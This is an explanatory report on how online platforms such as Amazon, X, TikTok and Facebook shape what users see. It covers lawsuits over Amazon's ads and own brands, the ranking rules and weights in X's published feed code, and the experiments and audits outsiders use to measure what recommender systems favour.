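Amazon's version may be a good choice for a shopper who wants a plain phone cable. Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon brands were about 30% cheaper than similar products and slightly more likely to arrive the same day or overnight. Average ratings were almost the same, at 4.52 stars for Amazon brands and 4.48 for the others, so the evidence for lower prices is much stronger than the evidence for better quality. A platform's own products can also push other sellers to cut their prices or improve.

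Amazon argues that advertising helps shoppers discover new products. Its early search results favoured items with many reviews and purchases, which hid newer ones. People searching for USB cables, for example, saw cables that had been popular for years, until advertisements introduced them to portable chargers. New films and videos face the same problem, and letting sellers pay for exposure is one way to address it.

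Bids can also carry information about quality. Suppose two coffee sellers each make $3 per bag. Customers of the better one come back three more times, so winning a customer is worth $12 to that seller and only $3 to the other. The better seller can afford to bid four times as much. But cable B's seller could afford a high bid because of its margin, and the platform can't tell from a bid alone whether it reflects quality or margin. Predicting what shoppers will click on or buy partly solves this problem.

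Amazon estimates that its auction makes shoppers 58% more likely to see ads they would consider clicking on or buying from than an auction that ranks ads by bid alone. Ranking by bid alone would be a poor system for almost everyone, and the comparison doesn't show whether shoppers would be better off with fewer ads.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, sued Amazon in September 2023. Its complaint (FTC, 2023) cites press reports that Amazon's engineers tested prominent ads and found a small short-term fall in the number of customers who bought something. The ads nevertheless made a lot of money. Marketing Dive repeats another example from the complaint, in which an ad for "Buck urine" appeared in a space meant for water-bottle ads.

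The complaint also alleges that Amazon added a "cost of defect" to its auction to deal with irrelevant ads. If this is a deduction from an ad's score, an advertiser could overcome it with a large enough bid, whereas a filter would remove the ad regardless of the bid. Amazon disputes the claim that its leaders told employees to accept more irrelevant ads.

### How steering can harm sellers and buyers

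In an October 2026 paper, Franck and Peitz examine how a platform's control over recommendations could harm competition, and group the possible harms into foreclosure and exploitation. Foreclosure means weakening rivals, either by diverting demand from suppliers who compete with a favoured offer or by making other routes to customers less attractive.

Suppose a platform's cable sells for $10 and is worth $15 to a buyer, while a rival's sells for $12 and is worth $18. Steering the buyer to the platform's cable reduces the buyer's gain from $6 to $5. If the rival loses so many sales that it leaves and the platform then charges $14, the buyer's gain falls to $1. But if the rival cuts its price to $9 to win customers back, buyers who choose its cable gain $9. Franck and Peitz point out that estimates of harm can even change sign depending on whether prices are assumed to stay fixed or sellers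 are assumed to respond.

Steering can do harm even when the platform isn't indispensable to sellers. Pires et al. (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, summarize models by Massimo Motta in which self-preferencing lowers total welfare because it keeps consumers from better or cheaper alternatives.

Foreclosure can also protect the platform's position as a gateway to customers. For example, the FTC alleges in its 2023 complaint that Amazon punishes sellers for charging less in other online stores. The FTC says many sellers therefore treat their Amazon price, which has to cover Amazon's fees, as the minimum they can charge anywhere. If so, the practice may raise prices even for shoppers who never use Amazon.

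Exploitation means using control over recommendations to take more money from sellers or buyers. Suppose an ad brings a seller 100 clicks a day, and the seller's free listing would have brought 60 without it, so the ad adds 40. If the platform moves free listings further down the page, and the seller's listing would now bring only 20 clicks without the ad, the same ad adds 80. The seller would then pay twice as much for it.

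The FTC makes a similar argument about Amazon, calling ads a necessary cost of doing business there. According to Digiday, the agency claims that shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on advertised products than on others. The figure probably overstates the effect of advertising, since sellers tend to advertise products they expect to sell and the ads appear in prominent places.

A platform can cause any of these harms without favouring its own products. A marketplace with no brands of its own could still push organic results far down the page to sell more ads. Conversely, a platform that ranks its own brand first might harm nobody if the product is good value and rivals can still reach customers.

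### European decisions on Google and Amazon

In the best-known case of a platform favouring its own service, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its shopping comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rival comparison sites. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

The Commission settled with Amazon in December 2022. Amazon promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer, and to show a second offer if its price or delivery was different enough from the first. The promise about the second offer lasts seven years and still applies. Because the Commission accepted these commitments, it never decided whether Amazon had broken the law.

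European enforcement has since moved partly to the Digital Markets Act, which generally bars designated platforms from ranking their own products and services above similar ones from other companies. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google twice under the act, for a total of €890 million. iBusiness' *890 Millionen Euro* (2026) reported that one fine concerned how Google Search displayed competing offers. Copenhagen Economics' *Playing Favourites?* (2026) lists the Amazon settlement and the new Google fine among the main European cases on self-preferencing.

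### American lawsuits against Amazon

Much of the FTC's 2023 antitrust lawsuit against Amazon concerns prices and fees, but it also alleges that Amazon buries organic results under recommendation widgets that display its private-label products. The Markup's *Amazon Ranks Its Own Products First, FTC Lawsuit Says* (2023) notes that such recommendations used to appear outside search, for example on product pages. Such widgets can't easily explain all of the advantage that Farronato and colleagues measured, because most of it remained when they excluded carousels from the analysis.

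The court has set the trial for late March 2027. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reported in October 2026 that Amazon wanted to postpone it because of possible delays to a separate California case. The public complaint is heavily redacted, including in its section on search, so a trial could reveal much more about how Amazon ranks products.

On 31 August 2026 the FTC and 22 states filed another lawsuit, this time over the prices sellers pay for ads. The FTC alleges that Amazon told advertisers the winner of an auction would pay one cent more than the next highest bid. Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges* quotes an example in which a seller bids $0.75 and pays about $0.61. The complaint alleges that in practice Amazon added a "soft reserve price" after the auction had chosen a winner.

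In the cable auction, B won with a bid of $1.00 and owed $0.75. If Amazon estimates that the place is worth $0.90 per click, B pays $0.90. If Amazon's estimate is $1.10, B keeps the place but pays its full bid of $1.00. According to the FTC, Sponsored Products advertisers paid their full bid 30% to 40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% of the time in 2024.

Amazon doesn't deny using soft reserves. It says that it has explained in its main advertising tool since 2018 that a bid is the maximum an advertiser could pay, and that the outdated descriptions were in materials that few people used. It also points out that the average cost per click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after adjusting for inflation.

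The flat cost is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amazon also says that winning bids fell by half over the same period. If the average winning bid had fallen from $2.00 in 2019 to $1.00 now while the winner kept paying $0.90, the cost would be flat, but advertisers would have gone from paying 45% of their bids to paying 90%. Amazon says it introduced soft reserves because relevant ads were winning at prices it considered too low. Without these reserves, advertisers would probably have paid less.

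The FTC says that sellers passed most of the extra cost on to shoppers, while Amazon replies that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices. Soft reserves don't directly change which ad wins, but they make each ad slot more profitable, which gives Amazon more reason to replace organic results with ads. PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon* (2026) explains that this is a consumer protection case about what Amazon told advertisers. If Amazon lost, it could describe its prices accurately and still show shoppers the same ads.

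## Rules added by hand to social media feeds

Staff at a social network can write rules that override the learned ranking for particular posts, topics or accounts, whereas bids and commissions in a marketplace enter the ranking through formulas that apply to every seller. A boost raises a post's score, and a demotion lowers it. A quota reserves places for one kind of post, a filter removes posts, and an exception exempts certain accounts from a rule.

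X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented case because it has published large parts of its ranking code several times since 2023.

### Where each rule acts

In August 2026 X published the working rules and weights for its "For You" feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of that code by someone who read it with the help of AI, describes a system that gathers a few thousand posts, keeps the best 50 and shows 35. Hand-written rules apply at almost every step. The table combines examples from the walkthrough with the list of filters in X's notes.

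| Stage | Type of rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | Filter | Removes posts containing words the user has muted |
| Adding up predictions | Boost | Raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts when user and author follow each other |
| After the sum | Quota | Can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about 15th place |
| After the sum | Demotion | Multiplies an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375, and so on down to 0.25 |
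| After the sum | Demotion | Multiplies posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 |
| After selection | Filter | Removes posts that fail safety checks |
| Assembling the feed | Fixed position | Puts suggestions of accounts to follow in sixth place |

The multipliers combine, so the third post by an author the user doesn't follow keeps 0.4375 × 0.75 of its score, or about a third. It needs a raw score about three times as high to compete with a first post from a followed account. Both demotions help prevent one prolific author the user doesn't follow from filling the screen. But someone at X chose 0.75, and a different number would change how much of each user's feed comes from accounts they don't follow.

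The boost for mutual followers can be large. If the model predicts a 2% chance of a reply to a post, the extra weight adds 0.02 × 15, or 0.30, to the score. Because X gives a like a weight of 0.5, this has the same effect as raising the predicted chance of a like by 60 percentage points. People may well want to see more of their friends' posts, but the rule adds little to a friend's post when the predicted chance of a reply is near zero. The rule favors posts likely to lead to conversation, which also keeps people active on X.

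X selects 15 more posts than it shows and uses the spares to replace any that fail the safety checks, so removing a post leaves no gap in the feed.

### Weights in the 2023 code

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, the weight was 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists penalties of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

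These weights multiplied the predicted probabilities that a particular user would take each action, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a report lowered a post's score by 0.0369, enough to cancel about 7 percentage points of like probability. The formula did not subtract 369 each time somebody reported a post.

These numbers are easy to misread. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, described a reply as worth 27 retweets, but 27 is the ratio to likes, and a retweet had twice the weight of a like. After the August 2026 release, many people repeated that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weights were −234 and 0.5. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is 40 times more valuable than a like"; Antipov, 2026) gives the right ratio, but the weights it compares apply to predicted actions. Reports and copied links are rare, so their weights have to be large to affect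 the ranking.

According to Twitter's notes to the 2023 code, staff first set the weights so that each prediction contributed about equally on average, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. The notes did not specify which metrics.

### The labels for Musk and for political parties

Four labels for authors attracted more attention than any other part of the 2023 code. One, "author_is_elon", marked Musk's posts, and Fortune (2023) reported that the others marked power users, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter soon deleted the labels and, in a note on the change, described them as code for collecting statistics. According to the note, Twitter used them to count how often the feed showed posts from each group, and they did not alter any post's score. Anil Dash, then chief executive of the software company Glitch, criticized the release but told Fortune that the reality behind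 the labels was probably quite boring.

The explanation is plausible, since a company that wants to treat both parties evenly has to count their posts. But a label used only for counting can still influence a ranking. If engineers check every A/B test for its effect on Musk's audience and reject the versions that shrink it, the system will come to favour Musk's posts even if no code boosts them. Nothing published shows that Twitter did this.

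In February 2023, six weeks before the release, the technology newsletter Platformer separately reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000. According to Platformer, Musk was angry that his post about the Super Bowl had drawn fewer views than President Biden's, and about 80 engineers worked on the problem. Musk called the article bogus. Multiplying scores by 1,000 would make predictions about the user almost irrelevant, since it would raise a score of 0.001 to 1.

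The labels neither confirm nor refute Platformer's report. Counting a person's posts is different from boosting them, but the published code was missing many of the settings it depended on, so a boost could not be ruled out.

### One model in place of many

PPC Land reported that X published the code of a new system on 20 January 2026, ten days after Musk promised to release it and to repeat the release every four weeks. The old system combined several models with hundreds of hand-engineered features, meaning inputs that staff had designed, such as a measure of how closely two users were connected. The new one relies mostly on a single transformer, the type of neural network behind modern chatbots. The transformer uses a record of what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared to predict how the user will respond to each candidate post.

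X wrote in its notes that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The same notes list filters, a demotion for repeated authors and an adjustment for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which are among the heuristics that remain. These rules act before or after the model runs, so they aren't features, which are the model's inputs.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that X changed the prediction model, but the final step still adds up weighted predictions to get the score.

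Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) describes what X held back in January:

- the weights, which X excluded "for security reasons" although it had published a set in 2023
- the trained model, meaning the numbers the transformer had learned, without which nobody could reproduce its predictions
- the training data

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release was "redacted" and gave only a pretence of allowing outside oversight. He added that shifting decisions into neural networks makes those decisions harder to understand, even for X's own engineers.

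### What later releases added

The next release came on 15 May 2026, nearly four months later. It contained new components for advertisements and candidate sourcing, a small trained model that anyone could run, and software that classifies posts for spam and rule violations. It still did not include the weights.

X released the weights on 13 August, along with much of the code that filters posts. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a report that the release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger. X kept the full-size model private.

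Weights have changed repeatedly since then. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a December 2026 release, lists the weight on "not interested" as −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August, and the weight of a like as 0.708, up from 0.5. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 to 79, even though its weight became more negative.

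X has also begun to label posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies will not count towards such a post's score. Mick believes the rule is in force but could not confirm it, because the last switch that controls it isn't in the public code.

This is a common obstacle in X's releases. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined an earlier version of the system, from 2025, by tracing each decision back from the finished feed to its source. They found 13 points where running code depended on something X had not published, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. For example, the code already included the 0.75 multiplier for accounts the user doesn't follow, but only as a default that a private setting could override. Some of the code was left over from 2023 and no longer did anything.

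X updated its 2023 code in 2025, adding 65,319 lines, though there had been long gaps between updates. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) is therefore not quite right in reporting that X never updated the code. Even if a release were complete and current, outsiders couldn't check that X runs the same code on its servers.

### Where objectives go when the rules disappear

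Removing hand-written rules leaves an operator with at least three other ways to decide what the feed favours.

One choice made by hand is which actions to predict. The January notes list fifteen, including likes, replies, time spent on a post, blocks and reports. None of them directly measures whether a post is accurate, so accuracy can affect the score only if it changes what people do. Mick reports that one listed action, bookmarking, has a weight of zero, so saving an article to read later does not directly raise its score.

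The weights are another rule added by hand. The example below applies two sets of weights to the same made-up model predictions about two posts. The weights for likes, replies and reports were 0.5, 13.5 and −369 in 2023, and 0.5, 5 and −234 in August 2026.

| | Family photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12% | 4% |
| Chance of a reply | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Chance of a report | 0 | 0.01% |
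| Score with 2023 weights | 0.128 | 0.145 |
| Score with August 2026 weights | 0.085 | 0.057 |

The argument ranks first under the 2023 weights, and the photo ranks first under the later ones. No rule in either case mentions politics or families. The transformer predicts what people will do, but however sophisticated it is, somebody still has to decide how much each action is worth.

Finally, rules added by hand affect the training data, because the model learns from what people did while earlier versions of the feed, with their boosts and demotions, decided what they saw. Suppose an old rule put an account's posts in front of a user 200 times, and the user liked 30 of them. If staff then delete the rule, the 30 likes stay in the user's history, and the model will reasonably predict more. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued after the 2023 release that data matters much more than code,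 because two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. If so, X's omission of the training data in January was more serious than its omission of the weights.

### Claims of a political slant

A learned ranking has objectives, but that doesn't mean anyone gave it political ones. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* describes accusations that X increases the reach of Musk and accounts close to his views while restricting opponents. It also says that many conservatives suspected the opposite when Jack Dorsey ran the company.

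A feed can favor one political side without anyone intending it. If one side's posts happen to provoke more replies, a ranking formula that gives replies a large weight will promote that side. Findings about the feed's effects, such as those from the randomized experiment summarized in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), therefore can't establish what X's staff intended. Evidence of intent would be something like a score adjustment tied to party, training examples chosen for their politics, or internal messages that discuss the aim.

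X adapted the design of its ranking model from an early version of Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. But X trains the ranking model on users' behaviour, so a political opinion expressed by Grok is poor evidence about the ranking. Political bias could enter more directly through the language models that X uses to label posts. If such a model classed one side's insults as abuse and the other side's as humour, posts from the first side would lose reach. X has withheld the instructions for at least some of these classifiers, so outsiders can't check for this by reading the code.

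The claim of a deliberate slant is therefore unproven, and X's releases can't disprove it either.

### "Heating" on TikTok

The rules in X's code apply automatically to whatever meets their conditions, but TikTok staff have also picked individual videos by hand. In January 2023, Forbes reported on internal documents about "heating", which meant pushing a chosen video into people's feeds until it reached a target number of views. Heated videos had no label visible to viewers and, according to one document, accounted for around 1–2% of all daily views.

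Employees told Forbes that TikTok had used heating to attract influencers and brands by giving them larger audiences. Some staff had also misused it to promote their own accounts or those of people they knew.

TikTok replied that it promotes some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said only a few U.S.-based people could approve promotion in the United States, and that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds.

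Both percentages may be correct, because the document's is a share of views and TikTok's seems to be a share of videos. If they cover the same period and country, which is uncertain, a heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one. The share of views is more informative for the user. Someone who sees 400 videos a day would get four to eight heated ones if they were spread evenly.

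Promoting unknown creators can benefit viewers for the same reasons that justify reserving exposure for new items. X does this with a published rule. In August 2026, a post could qualify if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. Heating could serve the same purpose, but creators had no way to know what would qualify, and viewers couldn't tell whether a heated post came from a promising newcomer, a business partner or an employee's friend.

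### A rule against spam replies

Few users would object to a rule that hides coordinated spam. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* describes how X's August 2026 code deals with spam in replies. A language model reads a conversation and proposes a list of spam posts. Fixed rules discard the list if it contains only one post, if it leaves out the newest reply, or if the person who started the conversation has already answered the suspected account. Otherwise, the newest reply's score drops to zero and the reply receives a label that can limit its visibility.

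Such checks are necessary because most replies are genuine. Suppose 2% of 10,000 replies are spam, and a classifier catches 90% of the spam but wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It will flag 180 spam replies and 294 genuine ones. X tolerates more wrongly flagged posts when they come from strangers, where a user loses little by missing a good post. If the user follows the author, 26 of the visibility checks do not apply.

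Other safety rules depend on time and place. X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations because of Brazilian electoral law. Facebook introduced temporary measures around the 2020 American election.

The exceptions to the spam rule are easier to question than the rule itself. The system doesn't check for spam in conversations started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and international organizations. Both exceptions have practical reasons, since spammers want large audiences and wrongly hiding an emergency service's warning could be dangerous. But small accounts get less protection from spam as a result, while prominent ones get more protection from mistakes, and X mentioned neither in its announcement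 of the release.

X withheld the language model's instructions so that spammers couldn't learn to evade them, which is a reasonable concern. In August it began testing a page where some users can download a summary of the labels applied to their account and posts over the past month. People whose replies were hidden may be able to find out there, but the page doesn't show readers of the conversation which replies they can't see.

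## How outsiders test what a recommender system favours

X's published code does not establish what its feed favours, and most platforms publish no code, so outsiders have to rely mainly on what the systems show people. They can run their own accounts, collect records from volunteers, check how well recommended items perform, or randomly assign people to different feeds. In the European Union, they can also apply to the largest platforms for data.

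### Automated test accounts

Researchers can program several accounts to behave identically except in one respect, then compare the recommendations. In a recent example described earlier, automated YouTube Shorts sessions differed in how long they played relevant videos.

Even accounts that behave identically can get different recommendations, because platforms test new versions on some users and add some randomness. Researchers have to measure this variation before they interpret any difference. Suppose two identical accounts share 70 of their first 100 recommendations, while two accounts that differ in watch time share 62. The second pair has 38 mismatches, but about 30 of them would probably have occurred anyway.

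Programmed accounts also tend to behave differently from people, few of whom finish every video on one topic and skip everything else. One remedy is to copy a real person's viewing history onto two accounts, then let one continue with the videos the person chose while the other follows the platform's recommendations. The difference between the two accounts estimates what the recommendations add to the person's own choices. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues cite a YouTube study that used such "counterfactual bots" as one of several that found little evidence of filter bubbles, meaning feeds that mostly show people what they already agree with.

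Automated accounts have no tastes, so this method can show what changes the recommendations but not whether anyone would have liked them.

### Donated data and browser extensions

Volunteers can supply records of what real people see. Some download their history from a platform and share it, but these files often list what the person watched or clicked and omit what they scrolled past. A browser extension, like the one Farronato and colleagues used on Amazon, records the page as it appears.

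Gauthier and colleagues paid X users in the United States $2 to $2.50 each time they ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts from each of their "For you" and "Following" feeds. The "For you" feed was algorithmic, while the "Following" feed at the time showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. In July 2023, 784 people ran the extension, and 599 did so about seven weeks later. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

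| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Both feeds belong to the same person at the same moment, so differences in whom people follow can't explain the gaps between them. Conservative posts made up a larger share of political posts in the algorithmic feed than in the other feed, both for Democrats (9.3% against 5.4%) and for everyone else (54.2% against 52.4%). But the largest differences were that the algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organizations and more entertainment.

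Only about one participant in eight ran the extension, which worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer and so missed what people saw on their phones. It also recorded only the posts X displayed, not those X considered but left out. The table therefore can't show whether news organizations' posts appeared less often because the model predicted few replies to them or because someone had written a rule against them.

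Browser extensions can alter a feed as well as record it. Gauthier and colleagues cite an independent experiment in which moving posts hostile to the other party up or down in X's feed changed how people felt about their political opponents. Such an experiment shows how a ranking can affect people, regardless of how X itself ranks posts.

### Outcome tests

A record of rankings may show that a platform puts its own products near the top, but not whether they deserve that position. An outcome test addresses this by comparing how products perform after the platform has ranked them. If the platform holds all products to the same standard, those in the same position should sell about equally well. If its own products sell worse than others in that position, it has probably held them to a lower standard. The test is attractive for cases such as Spotify's playlists, where nobody can specify in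 advance what an unbiased list would contain.

Suppose 4% of shoppers who see a marketplace's own products in third place buy them, compared with 6% for other sellers' products in the same place. With 1,000 showings of each kind, that is 40 sales against 60, a gap of only about two standard errors, which could just about be chance. With 10,000 showings of each, chance could not plausibly explain the same difference in rates. An outsider would then suspect favouritism, because giving the place to other sellers would apparently have produced 20 more sales per 1,000 showings.

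However, 4% and 6% are averages, and only marginal items, the ones that barely qualified, show a platform's standard. The table shows two marketplaces that give a place to any product whose chance of a sale is high enough. In each group, half the products are weak and half are strong.

| | Own products: weak, strong | Own average | Others: weak, strong | Others' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace 1 | 3%, 5% | 4% | 3%, 9% | 6% |
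| Marketplace 2 | 2%, 10% | 6% | 4%, 8% | 6% |

Marketplace 1 accepts any product with at least a 3% chance of a sale, whoever makes it. Its own products have a lower average chance only because other sellers have some very popular ones, so a test based on averages would wrongly conclude that it favours itself. Marketplace 2 does favour itself, since it accepts its own products at 2% but requires 4% from everyone else. The same test would miss this because its own products and other sellers' products have the same average.

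A sounder test compares products that nearly tied for the same place in the ranking. The platform can find these from its ranking scores. An outsider might look for products that often swap places in the same search, which suggests close scores, and check which sells better.

Sales may also be the wrong outcome to measure. A $15 cable that converts at 4% and a $10 cable that converts at 6% both bring in 60 cents per showing on average. A marketplace that ranks by revenue would rank them equally, and if its own cable were the $15 one, this would look like self-preferencing to a test based on sales.

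Few outsiders have conversion figures, but Spotify shows play counts to everyone, so outcome tests are easier to run on music than on shopping.

### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

It is hard to tell from records of feeds how they affect people's opinions, because people with different opinions already follow different accounts. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning feeds at random, because the groups should then be alike on average in everything else.

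The largest experiment of this kind ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the American presidential election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared users who kept the normal algorithmic feed with users who got the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

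The chronological feed cut the time people spent on both platforms and showed them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also reduced uncivil content and increased content from moderate friends. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

A second experiment in the project tested the effect of reshared posts by removing them from some Facebook users' feeds. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news as a result. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

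Guess and colleagues worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta had agreed to reject research designs only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons, and not to censor the findings. The academics had the final say over the text.

These terms protected the conclusions but did not keep the feed constant. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. The original paper did not report these changes, although they altered the feed it used as its baseline.

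Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that such content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one.

A rough calculation shows how much the changes might matter. Suppose untrustworthy content made up 10% of the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed, with 41% less, would have averaged 5.9%. The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% on those days, it would have averaged about 6.8% without them. That is 32% less than the chronological feed, which is still a substantial difference. The true figure could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election rumours may have hidden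 part of the effect.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have differed with a different alternative to Facebook's usual ranking. This only partly answers the objection that Facebook's ranking was itself unusual at the time. The objection is strongest against the finding about untrustworthy content. It is unknown whether attitudes would have differed if the control group had seen more misinformation.

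Platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while researchers are watching, although they don't accuse Meta of doing so in 2020.

### The 2023 experiment on X

Gauthier and colleagues didn't need X's cooperation for their experiment, because any user could choose between the two feeds. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one feed, paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023, and surveyed them afterward. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

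At the start, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the other 3,759. The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

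| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
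| Followed a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Every effect of switching the algorithm on is statistically significant except the last, which falls just short of significance. None of the effects of switching it off is significant, although the switch-off group was three times as large.

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on moved people's views in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions about policy and current events combined. This is a modest effect, but noticeable given that it took only seven weeks. It seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The algorithm did not detectably change which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party or how satisfied they were with life.

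About 85% of participants said they used their assigned feed all or most of the time. The table groups people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, so the effects on those who did were probably slightly larger than it shows.

### Why switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later switches it off still follows those accounts and keeps seeing their posts.

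The researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the study. Conservative accounts made up about 15% of posts for people who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout, and about 24% for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm. The algorithm had therefore changed even the feed that doesn't use it, so comparisons between the two feeds can understate its effect even if it has no influence on what people post.

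The levels in the final survey also fit this explanation. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 19.6% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 25.2% of those who had switched to the algorithm and 23.4% of those who had used it all along. Seven weeks on the algorithm apparently brought newcomers to about the level of established users.

However, the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, used X more often and relied on it more for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but unmeasured traits might explain some of it. People who make an effort to control their feed might also react more strongly to unfamiliar posts. A direct test would switch the algorithm on and later off for the same people.

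If the explanation is right, it may also account for the lack of political effects in the 2020 experiment, which only switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who left Facebook for an experiment in 2018 did become less polarized. Leaving removes the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. But nobody has published an experiment that switches Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it, and such people would be hard to find.

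### Why a political effect does not prove a political objective

The experiment is good evidence that X's feed moved some people's opinions to the right in 2023, but a ranking built for engagement can favour one side without anyone intending it. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, prefers this explanation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he describes such shifts in attitude as a possible "by-product of the attention economy".

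Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. This fits an engagement objective but isn't independent evidence for one, because posts also get more likes as a result of being promoted by the algorithm.

Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. This makes it less likely that Musk introduced the slant. He could still have noticed it and chosen to keep it, and Gauthier and colleagues list the owner's preferences among what such effects depend on.

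Evidence from other countries would help distinguish the two explanations. An engagement objective should favour the left wherever left-wing posts attract more engagement, while a general preference for conservative politics should favour the right everywhere.

### From an observed ranking to an objective

Franck and Peitz call this problem the "inferential gap" between a platform's design and its objectives. Outsiders can often see that an item is prominent without being able to tell whether the reason is relevance, payment, favouritism or strategy. In their paper on competition, Franck and Peitz separate four questions that an investigation has to answer:

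- How visible is each item, and how does visibility affect what users choose?
- What would the platform have shown otherwise?
- Why does it treat some items differently?
- Does the different treatment cause the harm that investigators suspect?

Most audits address the first question and have to assume an answer to the second. Farronato and colleagues, for example, estimated how many places higher Amazon's brands ranked than similar products. The third question is about the system's objective, and a more precise answer to the first doesn't answer it.

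Internal documents can be the most direct evidence of what a recommender system favours. Nobody could have learned from Spotify's playlists alone that managers had presented cheap background music to editors as having "improved margins". But a memo may record what one manager hoped for rather than what the company did, and outsiders usually see only what a source or an opposing lawyer has selected.

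Outsiders can also learn from changes over time when something alters a platform's incentives but not the quality of its products. For example, the ranking advantage of Amazon's own products fell after the EU designated the company a gatekeeper. A comparison group helps show how much of a fall is specific to the platform's own products. If they fall ten places after a new law and similar brands fall four, only about six places need a special explanation. Timing is harder to interpret around the 2020 election, because Facebook's emergency changes coincided with the surge in rumours.

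Investigators can look for cases where two possible objectives predict different rankings. Suppose an auditor suspects that a music service prefers songs with low royalties, but the service says it ranks by popularity. The auditor collects 100 pairs of similar songs and finds that the song with the lower royalty ranks higher in 84 of them. This looks like strong evidence that the service favours low-royalty songs.

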